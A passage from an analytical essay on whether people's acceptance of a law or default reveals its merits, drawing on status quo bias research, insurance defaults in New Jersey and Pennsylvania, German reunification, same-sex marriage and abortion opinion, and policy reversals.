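However, a follow-up with a similar design, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking*, found that on issues that mattered to them personally, people were less willing to follow Trump against their party's usual position and more willing to follow him towards it. The more people cared about an issue, the more one-sided their acceptance was. Even so, their acceptance on important issues isn't good evidence of a policy's merits, since a long-standing party position could produce the same pattern.

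A London School of Economics blog post (LSE 2019) describes another study in which familiarity with the issue mattered. Few people can tell whether shifting the balance between sales and income taxes is a liberal or a conservative idea, or how it would affect them. On ambiguous questions like this, people tended to follow their party whichever side it took. The researchers concluded that earlier work may have overstated how partisan people are, because people are much harder to persuade on some other issues.

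People can argue for the opposite of their own opinion. In experiments on what they call choice blindness, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers people had just given to a questionnaire, then asked them to explain those answers. Many didn't notice and defended the opposite of what they had said. Giving fluent reasons for a view therefore doesn't prove that someone endorses it. But these people believed the opinion they were defending was their own, and no policy had changed, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to living under the law they had just defended.

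### Policies whose effects are known

None of the experiments described so far had a correct answer. Nobody can say whether the students should have preferred the East Coast or whether a town should give most of its main street to cyclists. We therefore can't check whether people accept good policies more often than bad ones, so we can't tell a discriminating population from an adaptable one. In a laboratory, researchers can pay participants according to the results of a policy, so they know exactly whom it helps.

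*Learning to accept welfare-enhancing policies* (Janusch, Kroll and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people would come to accept a toll. In a game, participants in groups of six chose between two routes and experienced congestion before the researchers introduced the toll. They voted on the toll before, during and after these experiences. The researchers varied how much of the revenue went back to the players and how much information the players received before the final vote.

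The toll reduced congestion. At first some players voted against their own financial interest, but after experiencing the toll a majority voted in line with it. That is better evidence of learning than a simple rise in support, because status quo bias would make everyone more favourable to the toll, even players it left worse off. Players who vote in their own interest will reject a toll that costs them money. But money didn't explain every vote. Some of the players' beliefs and worldviews also predicted how they voted and when they came to find the toll acceptable or unacceptable.

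But the toll was designed to benefit the group, so the experiment can help estimate how often people accept a beneficial toll after trying it. That is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The denominator is how often they would accept a harmful toll, which none of the experiments in this section measured.

The researchers could easily give half the groups a well-chosen toll and half a toll so high that players earn less than with no toll. Everyone would play for the same number of rounds, receive the same kind of information and then vote on whether to keep the toll they had. Suppose 75% voted to keep the good toll. If 60% also voted to keep the bad one, a vote to keep a toll would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. If 15% did, the ratio would be 5.

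An experimenter can make toll A bad without changing anything else, and the only harm is that some players earn less. The two tolls need not be opposites, because the experiment would directly measure how well acceptance separates good policies from bad ones. However, the result would apply only to tolls whose costs show up in players' earnings within a few rounds. People might be much worse at rejecting a policy whose harm took ten years to appear.

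### Minutes in place of years

In the first experiment on street layouts, the median participant spent 58 seconds reading about the town. In the replication by Xiao and colleagues, people took a median of 20 to 31 seconds to choose an option, depending on the question, after they had read the description and answered questions about it. The experiments can detect causes of acceptance that work that quickly, such as loyalty to a politician or a preference for whatever is already there.

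These experiments can't capture what people learn from living under a policy. In the invented figures for the 20 and 40 limits, learning produced the whole nine-point difference between the two rises in support. If researchers had only described each limit to people for a minute, they would have found the causes that raise support for either limit but missed learning, which raised it for only one. Such an experiment may therefore make acceptance look more symmetrical than it would be after a few years.

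Samuelson and Zeckhauser give reasons to expect an error in the other direction. They think status quo bias should be stronger in real decisions than in their questionnaire, because people have lived with the existing arrangement, may have defended it to others, and often belong to an organization that expects them to keep it. People may not even notice that they have a choice, whereas the questionnaire always listed the alternatives. If people get used to a policy faster than they learn about its effects, acceptance of two opposite policies could be more equal after ten years than after ten minutes. Which effect is larger probably depends on how soon people feel the policy's consequences. Drivers notice a longer journey on the first morning, but a pension rule can be in place for decades before it affects most people.

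There is plenty of evidence about people who have lived with something for a long time, but usually none about similar people who lived with the opposite. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that stood over a coal deposit and had to move to a nearby valley. Planners offered the residents scores of possible layouts, and they chose one very like the winding streets they already had. Samuelson and Zeckhauser write that the residents might conceivably have kept any layout with centuries of history behind it. That may be true, but nobody had assigned a grid of straight streets to a similar town a few hundred years earlier, so there were no other residents to compare them with.

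## Default rules that differ between similar groups

Some groups have lived with opposite arrangements. In California, some electricity customers had a reliable supply while others had frequent power cuts. *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991) studied how much such customers valued reliability, and *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) summarizes the results. Customers ranked six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had.

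Of the customers with a reliable supply, 60.2% ranked their own service first, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's service at 30% lower rates. Of those with frequent power cuts, 58.3% ranked their own service first, and only 5.8% preferred the reliable service at 30% higher rates. The estimate for the symmetry test is therefore about two points, the difference between 60.2% and 58.3%. The groups differed little in income or electricity use.

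These customers knew what their service was like, unlike students who read that an option is already in place. But their experience may have changed what they needed. Kahneman and colleagues accept that people with frequent power cuts might have learned to cope with them, or come to enjoy dinner by candlelight. If so, each group could have been right to prefer its own service, and a newcomer could not tell from either group's preference which service to choose.

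The two offers also weren't exact opposites. A 30% cut takes a $100 bill down to $70, but a 30% rise takes a $70 bill only to $91. Customers were also answering a survey, not switching. They knew their answers would help the company set its policy, so some may have answered in a way meant to influence it.

### The right to sue in two states

Drivers made real decisions about car insurance in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which both let them choose between two kinds of policy. The full right to sue lets a driver hurt in an accident sue for pain and suffering, while the cheaper limited right allows this only for serious injuries. Drivers in New Jersey got the limited right unless they paid for the full one, whereas under Pennsylvania's 1990 law, drivers got the full right unless they chose the limited one.

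In early figures, 83% of New Jersey drivers kept the default, and Kahneman and colleagues reported a prediction that more drivers would have the full right in Pennsylvania. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, then used the two states as an example of how defaults affect real purchases. Howard Kunreuther, one of those colleagues, repeats the figures in a 2020 paper with Mark Pauly, *Do People Have a Bias for Low-Deductible Insurance?* In New Jersey, 80% of drivers kept the limited right, so only a fifth had the full right, while in Pennsylvania 75% kept the full right.

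Pennsylvanians gave up a saving by keeping the full right to sue, which was their default. In August 1990 the state's assigned-risk plan, which covers drivers whom ordinary insurers turn down, cut its rates for bodily injury cover. Herbers reports in *Choice No-Fault* that the cut for drivers in the plan's "clean" category was 51.5% with the limited right and 24.6% with the full one. If both cuts started from the same price, the limited right cost about 36% less. Insurance Journal (2004) reports that the minimum saving across the state had most recently been 15.3%, and that officials were raising it to about 40% on the kinds of cover that the choice affects. Drivers who had seen only the smaller saving had less reason to leave the default than the state later thought they should have.

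The two states also had different histories. Pennsylvania had repealed its limit on lawsuits in 1984 (Regan 2001, *Determinants of The Selection of Full or Limited Tort Auto Insurance*), so its drivers already had the full right to sue when the choice was introduced. In New Jersey, the Senate's *Statement to Senate, No. 2637* (1988) describes the new law as revising, among other things, the state's no-fault thresholds for suing. Drivers in each state may have been keeping what they were used to as well as the form's default.

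Insurance-Canada.ca describes a study by the Insurance Research Council in which people claiming on their own injury cover in New Jersey reported costs 51% higher than in Pennsylvania, and were more than twice as likely to hire a lawyer. People who hire lawyers more often should, if anything, value the right to sue more, yet far fewer people in New Jersey bought it.

A 1990 experiment described by Kahneman and colleagues removed most of these differences by giving two groups the same choice on paper, with different defaults. Of those who saw New Jersey's version, 23% bought the full right, while 53% of those who saw Pennsylvania's kept it. The default therefore changed the share with the full right by 30 points, compared with a gap of 55 points between the states. The other 25 points could come from differences between the states, or from the greater effort of changing a real policy.

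### Four types of driver

Suppose for now that drivers in the two states are alike. We can then sort them by what they would do under each default.

| Type | With the limited right as default | With the full right as default |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the limited right | Keeps it | Switches to limited |
| Always prefers the full right | Switches to full | Keeps it |
| Rule-follower | Keeps it | Keeps it |
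| Contrarian | Switches to full | Switches to limited |

The drivers who kept New Jersey's default are those who always prefer the limited right plus the rule-followers, and together they make up 80%. The drivers who kept Pennsylvania's are those who always prefer the full right plus the rule-followers, and they make up 75%. The two figures add up to 155%. That total counts rule-followers twice and contrarians not at all, while everyone else appears once. Since all four types together make up 100%, the extra 55% must be the rule-followers minus the contrarians:

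rule-followers = 55% + contrarians

At most 20% of drivers are contrarians, because every contrarian in New Jersey is among the 20% who bought the full right. So the share of rule-followers is between 55%, if there are no contrarians, and 75%, if 20% of drivers are contrarians. The shares of the other types follow by subtraction.

| Contrarians | Rule-followers | Always limited | Always full |
|---|---|---|---|
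| 0% | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 65% | 15% | 10% |
| 20% | 75% | 5% | 0% |

If nobody would choose the opposite of whatever default they were given, the 20% who left New Jersey's default are exactly the people who always prefer the full right, and the 25% who left Pennsylvania's are exactly those who always prefer the limited one.

If a New Jersey official cited the 80% as approval of the limited right, a critic could reply that 55 of those 80 points, more than two-thirds, came from people who would have kept the full right just as readily if it had been the default. Only the other 25 points came from people who would have chosen the limited right even if the full right had been the default. If some people choose against whichever default they are given, the official's position is even weaker, because fewer than 25 points came from people who would have chosen the limited right under either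 default.

The estimate for the symmetry test is 80 minus 75, or five points. It equals the share of drivers who always prefer the limited right minus the share who always prefer the full one. It is five in every row of the table, so it doesn't indicate how many rule-followers there are. If half the drivers in each state had kept the default, the estimate would be zero, but there might be no rule-followers, with half the drivers always preferring one policy and half always preferring the other. To find out how many drivers would accept either policy, we have to add the two rates instead of subtracting them.

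The sum is informative only when the rates are high. For the electricity survey, the same calculation shows only that between 18.5% and 58.3% of customers would have ranked their own service first whichever group they were in. Even that range assumes the two sets of offers were comparable.

### Are there really contrarians?

A contrarian might distrust whatever an insurer offers first. To see how common such people are, Kunreuther and Pauly ran an online experiment in which 811 people chose between a low-deductible and a high-deductible health plan, with one plan as the default. They then chose again with the same prices and the same risk of illness, but with the other plan as the default. One person in a hundred would play for real money.

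Of these people, 58% chose the same plan both times, 23% kept the default both times, and 19% left it both times. Random clicking would have produced similar figures (50%, 25% and 25%), so many of the 19% may have been careless rather than deliberately rejecting the default.

Having people choose twice can also change the result. In the first round, about 52% kept the low deductible when it was the default, and about 60% kept the high one when that was the default, which implies that rule-followers outnumbered contrarians by 12 percentage points. Over the two rounds, the difference was only four points. Some people who would have followed a new default may have remembered their earlier choice and repeated it.

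If 19% of drivers were contrarians, 74% would be rule-followers and only 1% would always prefer the full right. That is hard to believe of a policy that people pay extra for. Inattention produces rule-followers, but a driver has to make an effort to be a contrarian. Contrarians are therefore probably less common in car insurance than in an online experiment where changing plans takes a click.

### What people who leave a default reveal

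People who go against a default can also help us estimate what drivers want. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use the term "frame" for a feature of a decision, such as a default, that can change what people choose without changing what they prefer. If there are no contrarians, meaning people who would go against the frame whichever option it favored, then anyone who goes against the frame would have chosen the same option under either frame. Goldin and Reck call these people consistent and take their choices to reflect their preferences.

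In New Jersey 20% went against the default, and in Pennsylvania 25% did. So 45% of drivers are consistent, and the share of them who prefer the full right is:

20 ÷ (20 + 25) = 44%

If the states are comparable, the share of Pennsylvania drivers who kept the full right because they wanted it is the same as the share of New Jersey drivers who paid for it. We don't have to know which Pennsylvania drivers those were.

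Goldin and Reck apply the method to an American company that changed its pension default in April 1998. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1% enrolled. When the company enrolled them automatically, 85.9% stayed in and 14.1% left. The consistent employees were the 49.1% who would sign up themselves and the 14.1% who would leave after being enrolled automatically, or 63.2% in all. Of these, 77.7% preferred to be in the plan.

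Between 49.1% and 85.9% of all employees prefer enrollment. The range is wide because the other 36.8% followed the default, so all of them might prefer to be in the plan, or none might. By the same reasoning, between 20% and 75% of drivers prefer the full right, so the choices in the two states don't show which policy most drivers prefer.

### When the assumptions fail

These calculations are valid only if the two groups are comparable. The pension figures come from a single company, and the employees it hired before and after the change had similar characteristics. New Jersey and Pennsylvania are less alike. If 20% of New Jersey drivers always prefer the full right but 35% of Pennsylvania drivers do, then only 40% of Pennsylvania drivers are rule-followers, not 55%, because 75% kept the default and 35% wanted it anyway. In the extreme case, 80% of New Jersey drivers prefer the limited right,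 75% of Pennsylvania drivers prefer the full one, and nobody is following a rule. That is unlikely, because the default also affected choices in the experiment on paper.

If some people are contrarians, not everyone who leaves a default is consistent. In comparable groups, equal numbers of contrarians leave each default, which pulls the estimated preference towards 50%. If 10% of drivers are contrarians, only 25% are consistent, and 40% of those prefer the full right, compared with 44% in the simple calculation. Goldin and Reck show that the method still identifies which option most consistent people prefer, and that the true majority is at least as large as the estimate.

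But contrarians make the preferences of the whole population much less certain. For pensions, the lowest possible share who prefer enrollment falls from 49.1% to 35%. Most people could even choose one option under both defaults when most of them prefer the other. For example, 30% of people might always choose A and 10% always choose B, with 30% rule-followers and 30% contrarians. Then 60% choose A under either default. If all the rule-followers and contrarians prefer B, 70% of people prefer B.

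Consistent drivers may also have different preferences from rule-followers. If the two groups have the same preferences, 44% of all drivers prefer the full right. But a driver who wants the limited right has an obvious reason to act, because it saves money straight away, while a driver who would prefer the full right may not think about lawsuits until after an accident. If 70% of rule-followers would prefer the full right once they had thought about it, 58.5% of all drivers would prefer it (20% plus 70% of 55%).

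Goldin and Reck found signs of such a difference in the pension data. When they grouped employees by pay, age, sex and race, the groups with more consistent employees also had more people who preferred enrollment. If the same is true within the groups, rule-followers were less likely than consistent employees to prefer enrollment, and the share of all employees who preferred it was between 49.1% and 77.7%. Estimating preferences separately for each group and then combining them would improve on this range, but only if consistent employees and rule-followers with the same characteristics have the same preferences.

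Another way is to find a change that makes people less likely to follow the default without changing what they want. Suppose both states introduced a simpler form, and the share of drivers leaving the default rose from 20% to 35% in New Jersey and from 25% to 30% in Pennsylvania. Another 20% of drivers would now be consistent, and three-quarters of them (15 of the 20 points) would prefer the full right. That would be a reason not to assume that drivers who still follow the default share the preferences of the 45% who were consistent under the old form. These figures are invented, but a state could run such a trial.

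The method also fails if people make the same mistake under both defaults, because comparing the defaults can't reveal it. If drivers everywhere underestimate the risk of a bad accident, some will choose the limited right under either default, although the full one would suit them better.

### When a person's choice reverses

An observer could decline to infer what rule-followers prefer. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. They use "ancillary conditions" for features of a choice, such as a default or a status quo label, that can affect behaviour but that an outside planner should not count as part of the options. If a person's choice reverses when only such a condition changes, their criterion doesn't rank the options for her.

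If no drivers are contrarians, the rule favors the limited right for 25% of drivers and the full right for 20%, and gives no ranking for the other 55%. Contrarians' choices also reverse when the default does, so if 20% of drivers were contrarians, the rule would give no ranking for 95% of drivers. It would also give no ranking for Mary, who is content with whichever health plan she has.

Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity because they don't want an economist to overrule people's choices. They prove that no rule that avoids overruling them can rank more options than theirs. Goldin and Reck object that the rule gives no information about the people whose behaviour the default changes. The rule is also hard to apply, because researchers usually see each person under only one default and so can't tell whose choice would reverse.

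Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to set aside choices that people made when they were confused or manipulated. Suppose investigators found that Pennsylvania's insurers had hidden the cheaper option in small print. If we ignored Pennsylvania's choices for that reason, only those made under New Jersey's default would remain, and the rule would favor the limited right for the rule-followers. If we ignored New Jersey's choices instead, it would favor the full right for the same people. So anyone who sets choices aside needs a reason that doesn't depend on which policy they prefer. Bernheim and Rangel ask for such reasons to be explicit and, where possible, objective.

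### Staying put without choosing

Drivers, like employees automatically enrolled in a pension, can keep a default without having any opinion of it. Herbers reports that more than three-quarters of insured drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania either chose the default option or made no choice, but this total doesn't show how many did each.

In Texas, where households can choose their electricity supplier, Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller (2015) found that households rarely looked for another supplier, and that those who did look still favored the one they had. Households that never look may not know what other suppliers offer, while those that look and stay have shown some attachment to their supplier, although it may be to a familiar name. Hortaçsu and colleagues also estimate that low-cost ways of informing households could noticeably benefit them, which suggests that many had stayed with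 a supplier they would not have picked with better information.

To find out why people keep a default policy, researchers could ask them whether they know which policy they have and what the other one costs, and whether they would switch if someone else filled in the form. If most didn't know they had a choice, a critic could still say that their acceptance was no evidence for the default. But it would be misleading to add that they would be happy with either policy, because many would never have considered the other one.

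Most laws, unlike defaults, also don't let people opt out. A New Jersey driver who disliked the limited right could pay to leave it, but a Samoan who disliked driving on the left could not pay to drive on the right. The share of people who keep a default is a rough measure of acceptance, but where nobody can opt out, researchers have to rely on surveys, protests or votes. People may also rationalize a law more than a default, since Laurin's studies suggest that they make the best of things when they feel stuck.

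So the range of 55% to 75% is an estimate of how many drivers would keep either default, not of how many would accept either rule if it were compulsory. A driver who paid extra for the full right to sue might have put up with the limited one if the state had given her no alternative, and a driver who never opened the insurer's letter might have joined a protest if the state had abolished his right to sue.

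## Laws and regimes that went in opposite directions

Similar groups of people have occasionally lived under opposite systems that they couldn't opt out of. Most East Germans, for example, had no way out of communism after their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, whereas drivers could choose their car insurance. Some countries have also made a change and later reversed it. These cases are less controlled than experiments, but people lived with the results for years instead of reading about them briefly.

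### East and West Germany

The Allies divided Germany after the Second World War. East Germany became a communist state with nearly equal pay. In 1988, graduates there took home 15% more than blue-collar workers, compared with 70% more in West Germany. The two countries reunited in October 1990 under the western system, and researchers could then ask people from both the same questions.

*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) compares the answers of East and West Germans in a large household survey. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who are unemployed, ill, old or in need of care. After adjustment for income, education, work and family, East Germans in 1997 were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely, depending on the question, to say only or mostly the state. About a quarter of the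 gap disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for the subsidies that the poorer eastern states received. They attribute the rest to life under communism.

East and West Germans each leaned towards the system they had lived with, as a critic using the symmetry argument would expect. The researchers had also considered whether an intrusive state might have turned people towards free markets, but found the opposite. However, people were asked who should provide financial security, not what they thought of the communist regime. Around 3 million people had left East Germany for the West before the Wall went up. Even East Germans who had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990 favoured state provision more than West Germans did in 1997, on most of the questions. These protesters had come to want one part of the system although they opposed the government that ran it.

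The main rival explanation is that East and West Germans already differed before communism. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, compared 854 counties using prewar records. In 1925 blue-collar workers made up 35.6% of the labour force in the future West, and their share was 11.8 percentage points higher in the future East. In December 1924 left-wing parties won 25.4% of the vote in the West and 40.6% in the East. About a fifth of the eastern population then moved west before 1961, probably including many of the people who most disliked communism. East Germans might therefore have wanted more from the state in 1997 even if they had never lived under a communist government.

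These differences could account for some of the gap, but they don't easily explain why it was so much larger among older people. The gap was between 3 and 11 points among people born after 1975, who were still children when the Wall fell, and between 21 and 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. On some questions, the strongest support for the state in the East came from people born between 1931 and 1945, who had spent most of their working lives under communism, rather than from older people who had known another system as adults. Becker and colleagues accept that studies based on years spent under the regime point to lasting effects, but think simple comparisons of East and West risk exaggerating them.

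Between 1997 and 2002, the gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. At that pace it would have closed 20 to 40 years after reunification. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that about two-thirds of the narrowing came from people changing their minds and a third from younger people replacing older ones. But when interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, the gap had narrowed significantly since 2002 on only one of the five, support for the unemployed. At this slower pace, views on who should support the sick would not converge until about 2115. Much of the narrowing since 1997 came from West Germans becoming more favourable to state provision.

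### Democracies and dictatorships

Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2023), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, studied whether people come to support the political system they live under. Using surveys of about 560,000 people in 110 countries, they compared age groups that had spent different numbers of years under democracy since age six. Their index of support combined approval of democracy with opposition to rule by the army, experts or a strong leader who can ignore parliament.

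Ten more years under democracy raised support for it by about 4% of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to roughly the 52nd percentile. Almost all of this effect came from years in which democracy had performed well, with economic growth, little corruption, peace or good public services. The standard for success was low. For growth, it excluded only about the worst quarter of years. Years under an unsuccessful democracy didn't raise support significantly.

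Acemoglu and colleagues found little evidence that living under a successful dictatorship made people favour dictatorship. Living under a democracy did make people favour democracy, but only if it was successful. If people simply accepted whatever system they lived under, dictatorships and unsuccessful democracies would have gained support too. Support for a democracy is therefore some evidence that it had served people well. However, the study's index may miss some support for dictatorships, because someone who was content under a one-party state would not necessarily want the army to rule.

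Two checks count against another possibility, that people's attitudes changed first and brought democracy about. A country's experience of democracy before a person was born had no significant effect on that person's support for democracy. The main results were also similar for immigrants, whose experience of democracy depended on where they came from and how old they were when they left. Support may still help democracies succeed. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracies with more public support were less prone to coups and grew more steadily after economic shocks.

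Evidence from East Germany suggests that authoritarian rule can also create support, at least for some of what it provides. But there too, support depended on how the regime had treated people. Near the border with West Germany, the authorities forced whole villages to move and restricted people even more than elsewhere. Becker and colleagues describe a study by Avdeenko (2018), which found that the successor to the communist party later won a smaller share of the vote in this area than in the rest of the East, although the communist vote there had been, if anything, higher before the war.

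### States that banned same-sex marriage and states that allowed it

Between 1992 and the start of 2014, 37 American states passed statutes against same-sex marriage and 30 banned it in their constitutions, while 19 recognized it. Barclay and Flores, in *Backlash, Consensus, or Naturalization*, estimated public support for same-sex marriage in each state and year. Most states had too few polls, so they used national polls to estimate the views of demographic groups and weighted the groups by their share of each state's population. They then estimated how support changed when a state changed its law.

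| Event in the state | Change in support for same-sex marriage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Legislature passes a bill for same-sex marriage or civil unions | +4.9 |
| Each year that same-sex marriage is legal | +1.1 |
| Constitution bans same-sex marriage | −3.3 |
| Each year that the ban remains | +0.3 |

Opinion at first moved in the same direction as the law, both in states that legalized same-sex marriage and in states whose constitutions banned it. Where it was legal, support kept growing and after ten years was about 11 points higher than it would otherwise have been. Where it was banned, support took about 12 years to recover from its initial drop. Status quo bias could explain the first movement in both groups, but it doesn't explain why only legalization kept gaining support.

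Support for same-sex marriage might have been rising faster anyway in the states that legalized it. The estimates allow for permanent differences between states and for laws passed elsewhere, but not for a separate trend in each state. Barclay and Flores point out that support had not been rising unusually fast beforehand in many of these states. Between 1992 and 2002, it rose by 1.2 points a year in Massachusetts and 1.1 in Michigan, though it started at 35% in Massachusetts and 21% in Michigan. However, the figures for 2014 and 2015 are extrapolations, so they can't show how people responded to the laws that took effect in those years.

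Flores and Barclay, in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, avoid some of these problems by using surveys that questioned the same people before and after the Supreme Court's 2013 decisions on same-sex marriage. Anti-gay attitudes fell most among residents of states where same-sex marriage became legal.

*Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu et al., 2019) analysed about a million responses collected over 12 years from visitors to a website that measures both reported attitudes and automatic associations. Bias was already falling before states legalized same-sex marriage, and it fell at "roughly double the rate" afterwards, according to a passage quoted in Pacific Standard's *Legalizing Gay Marriage Reduced Homophobia*. But in states that never passed their own law, bias rose after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex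 marriage nationwide in 2015.

People responded in opposite ways to the same change, depending on whether their own state had made it. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, told McGill University (2019) that support in the remaining states may not yet have reached a tipping point at which most people would accept the ruling. He also said that changing attitudes may have led to the laws, as well as the laws changing attitudes. If so, some of the faster fall in bias in the states that legalized came from whatever had persuaded them to do it.

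Opinion also seems to have followed the law in states that banned same-sex marriage. *The Effects of Same-Sex Marriage Laws on Public Health and Welfare* (Francis, Mialon and Peng) found evidence that bans reduced tolerance of gay people. But many of these bans followed a public vote, and the campaign may have had its own effect. *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* (Donovan and Tolbert) found that religious people in states that voted on marriage felt less warmly towards gay men and lesbians after the campaign, whatever the resulting policy. Some of the 3.3-point fall in tolerance could therefore be a response to months of hostile publicity rather than to living under a ban.

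### Abortion after Roe and after Dobbs

In 1973 the Supreme Court gave American women a constitutional right to abortion in Roe v. Wade. In 2022 it took that right away in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization, and more than a dozen states then banned nearly all abortions. If people came to accept whatever the law was, support for legal abortion should have risen after Roe and fallen after Dobbs.

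In 1972, the year before Roe, 49% of Americans thought that a woman should be able to have an abortion if she was too poor to afford another child. Support rose in the year after Roe, but the increase did not last, and in 2016, after more than four decades of legal abortion, it was 43%. Over a shorter period, from 1988 to 2016, support for same-sex marriage rose from 12% to 59%. Americans could clearly change their minds, but living under Roe did not lead more of them to approve of abortion for this reason.

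The Dobbs decision didn't make restrictions more popular either. The Pew Research Center found that 61% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases in March 2022, three months before the decision, compared with 62% shortly after it and 63% in April 2024. Pew also found that in states with bans, the share of people who wanted abortion to be easier to obtain rose by about 12 points between 2019 and 2023. This suggests that the stable national figures weren't hiding a rise in opposition to abortion in those states that was offset by a fall elsewhere.

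That rise could have happened without anyone changing their mind. "Easier" means easier than under the law at the time, so a woman who had always wanted abortion to be legal in the first three months might have opposed making it easier in 2019 and supported making it easier in 2023. Opinion measured against the current law can therefore look like a reaction to a change in the law even when people want the same thing as before.

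Voters in two states also responded differently to abortion bans in November 2024. Florida had banned most abortions after six weeks of pregnancy that May, and 57% of its voters supported a constitutional amendment to restore wider access, which failed because it needed 60%. In South Dakota, where the law banned nearly all abortions, 59% voted against loosening it. But South Dakota was already the more conservative state, so its vote is weak evidence that living under the ban had made people accept it.

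In Laurin's theory, people make the best of what they feel stuck with, so opinion may have changed so little partly because neither side had to regard the law as permanent. Opponents of Roe spent almost 50 years trying to overturn it, and after Dobbs, Roe's supporters could campaign for state laws and ballot measures. Party loyalty may also have kept opinion stable, since Democratic and Republican politicians increasingly took opposite sides.

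### A winter of dark mornings

In January 1974, during an oil crisis, the United States began what Congress intended to be almost two years of continuous daylight saving time. The evenings were lighter, but many children had to go to school in the dark. In polls, 79% of Americans approved of the change in December 1973, before it began, and only 42% in February 1974. That October, Congress restored standard time for the coming winter.

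Approval fell by 37 points in about two months, although status quo bias would have raised it once the new clocks were in force. People had presumably imagined the lighter evenings more clearly than the darker mornings. They also experienced the worst of the change first, because it began in winter and made no difference in summer, when the clocks would have been forward anyway. If it had begun in April, they would have had months to get used to the idea before the first dark morning. The oil embargo also eased during 1974, which weakened the original reason for the change.

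Russia adopted permanent summer time in 2011, and many people complained about the dark mornings. In 2014 it switched to permanent winter time, but two years later several regions moved their clocks forward again. People can reject both a change and its opposite, so their rejecting one doesn't show that they would have accepted the other.

### Britain joins and leaves

Britain joined the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, in 1973. Two years later, 67% of voters chose to stay. In October 2017, before Britain left the EU, YouGov found that 42% of people thought the country had been right to vote to leave. Britain left in January 2020. By January 2025, 30% thought the vote had been right and 55% thought it had been wrong.

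Soon after each change, people accepted joining far more readily than leaving. But the 1975 referendum and the 2025 polls are hard to compare. In 1975 the government and most newspapers recommended staying in, and voters who wanted to leave had to support another major change. Pollsters in 2025 asked only whether the vote to leave had been right. The pandemic and a sharp rise in energy prices followed soon after Britain left, and some people may have blamed Brexit for their effects. Older people, who had been more likely to vote Leave, were also dying, while younger people, who mostly preferred the EU, were reaching voting age.

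The result also depends on when we measure acceptance. In 1975, 67% of UK voters chose to stay in the European Community, but in 2016, 52% voted to leave the EU. Opinion of Brexit could change again.

Acceptance can be evidence for a change only because people sometimes refuse changes, as in these cases, and only if they refuse bad changes more often than good ones. The dark mornings were a real fault of the 1974 clock change, so people probably refused it on its merits. When people judge a law mainly by which party supports it, their refusal is much weaker evidence of whether the law is good.

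### When the old options return

Elster's theory of adaptive preferences suggests how a reversal can show why people accepted something. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he distinguishes wants that have shrunk to fit a person's limited options from wants that have changed because the person learned something. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox wants the grapes again once someone gives him a ladder, his dislike was only an adaptation, whereas if he had eaten them before and found them sour, he would still leave them alone.

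Adaptive preferences should revert when the missing options return, while learned ones should persist. East Germans got many options back in 1990. Becker and colleagues describe research showing that they then bought more unfamiliar western foods than West Germans did, and gained more weight. IMFS's *Prof. Michael Haliassos in the "Journal of Monetary Economics" zum Finanzverhalten* summarizes a study in which East Germans' use of loans and other financial products quickly rose to at least the western level, and their use of consumer debt went above it. By this criterion, any contentment East Germans had felt with fewer foods and no credit cards was adaptive.

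East Germans were slower to accept the stock market. According to Becker and colleagues, they still invested significantly less in shares in the 2000s. The gap seemed larger in cities that the communist government had treated as showcases. East Germans who had suffered from pollution or religious repression under communism invested more. So people in the same country, with the same new options, reverted on some things and not on others.

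The gap between East and West Germans' views about the state narrowed after reunification, partly because individuals changed their minds, but most of it remained. Elster's criterion would count the part that disappeared as adaptation and the rest as learning. But a preference for state provision can also persist without anyone having learned that it works better, because families pass the preference on or because schools and newspapers taught it for 40 years. East Germans' children who were born in the 1990s never lived under communism, yet on two of the five questions they were significantly more in favour of state provision than the children of West Germans. Parents' views strongly predicted their children's.

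The narrowing is ambiguous too. East Germans who moved towards western views may have dropped an adaptation to communism, or they may have been adapting to capitalism. To tell which, we would have to return them to the old system and see whether they changed back. Elster's criterion is therefore most useful when the old options return and the new ones remain available, as with the foreign food, and less useful when one system replaces another.

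### The changes that survive

Governments don't choose laws at random. Massachusetts legalized same-sex marriage in 2004, and support for it there was already much higher than in most states at the start of the 1990s. A few years after legalization, most people in Massachusetts and in a conservative state with a ban might have accepted their own state's law but refused the other's. When governments choose laws that fit local opinion, acceptance can look two-way even though people in each place would accept only their own law.

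Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing how opinion changed after each law instead of how high it was, as Barclay and Flores did, although opinion may already have been moving in different directions in different states. They can also look for places where an outside authority imposed the change. The rise in bias after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling shows that acceptance in states that chose same-sex marriage didn't predict how other states would respond. Researchers could also compare places where a referendum on the law narrowly passed with places where it narrowly failed. Opinion in those places would have been similar beforehand, so later differences would more likely come from the law.

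Repeal adds a second kind of selection. The year-round daylight saving time of 1974 won't appear on a list of laws that Americans have learned to live with, because Congress abandoned it within a year. Suppose a country makes 200 changes, half of them good. People accept 80 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones, and the government repeals four-fifths of the changes they refuse.

| | Good changes | Bad changes |
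|---|---|---|
| Accepted and kept | 80 | 50 |
| Refused but kept | 4 | 10 |
| Refused and repealed | 16 | 40 |

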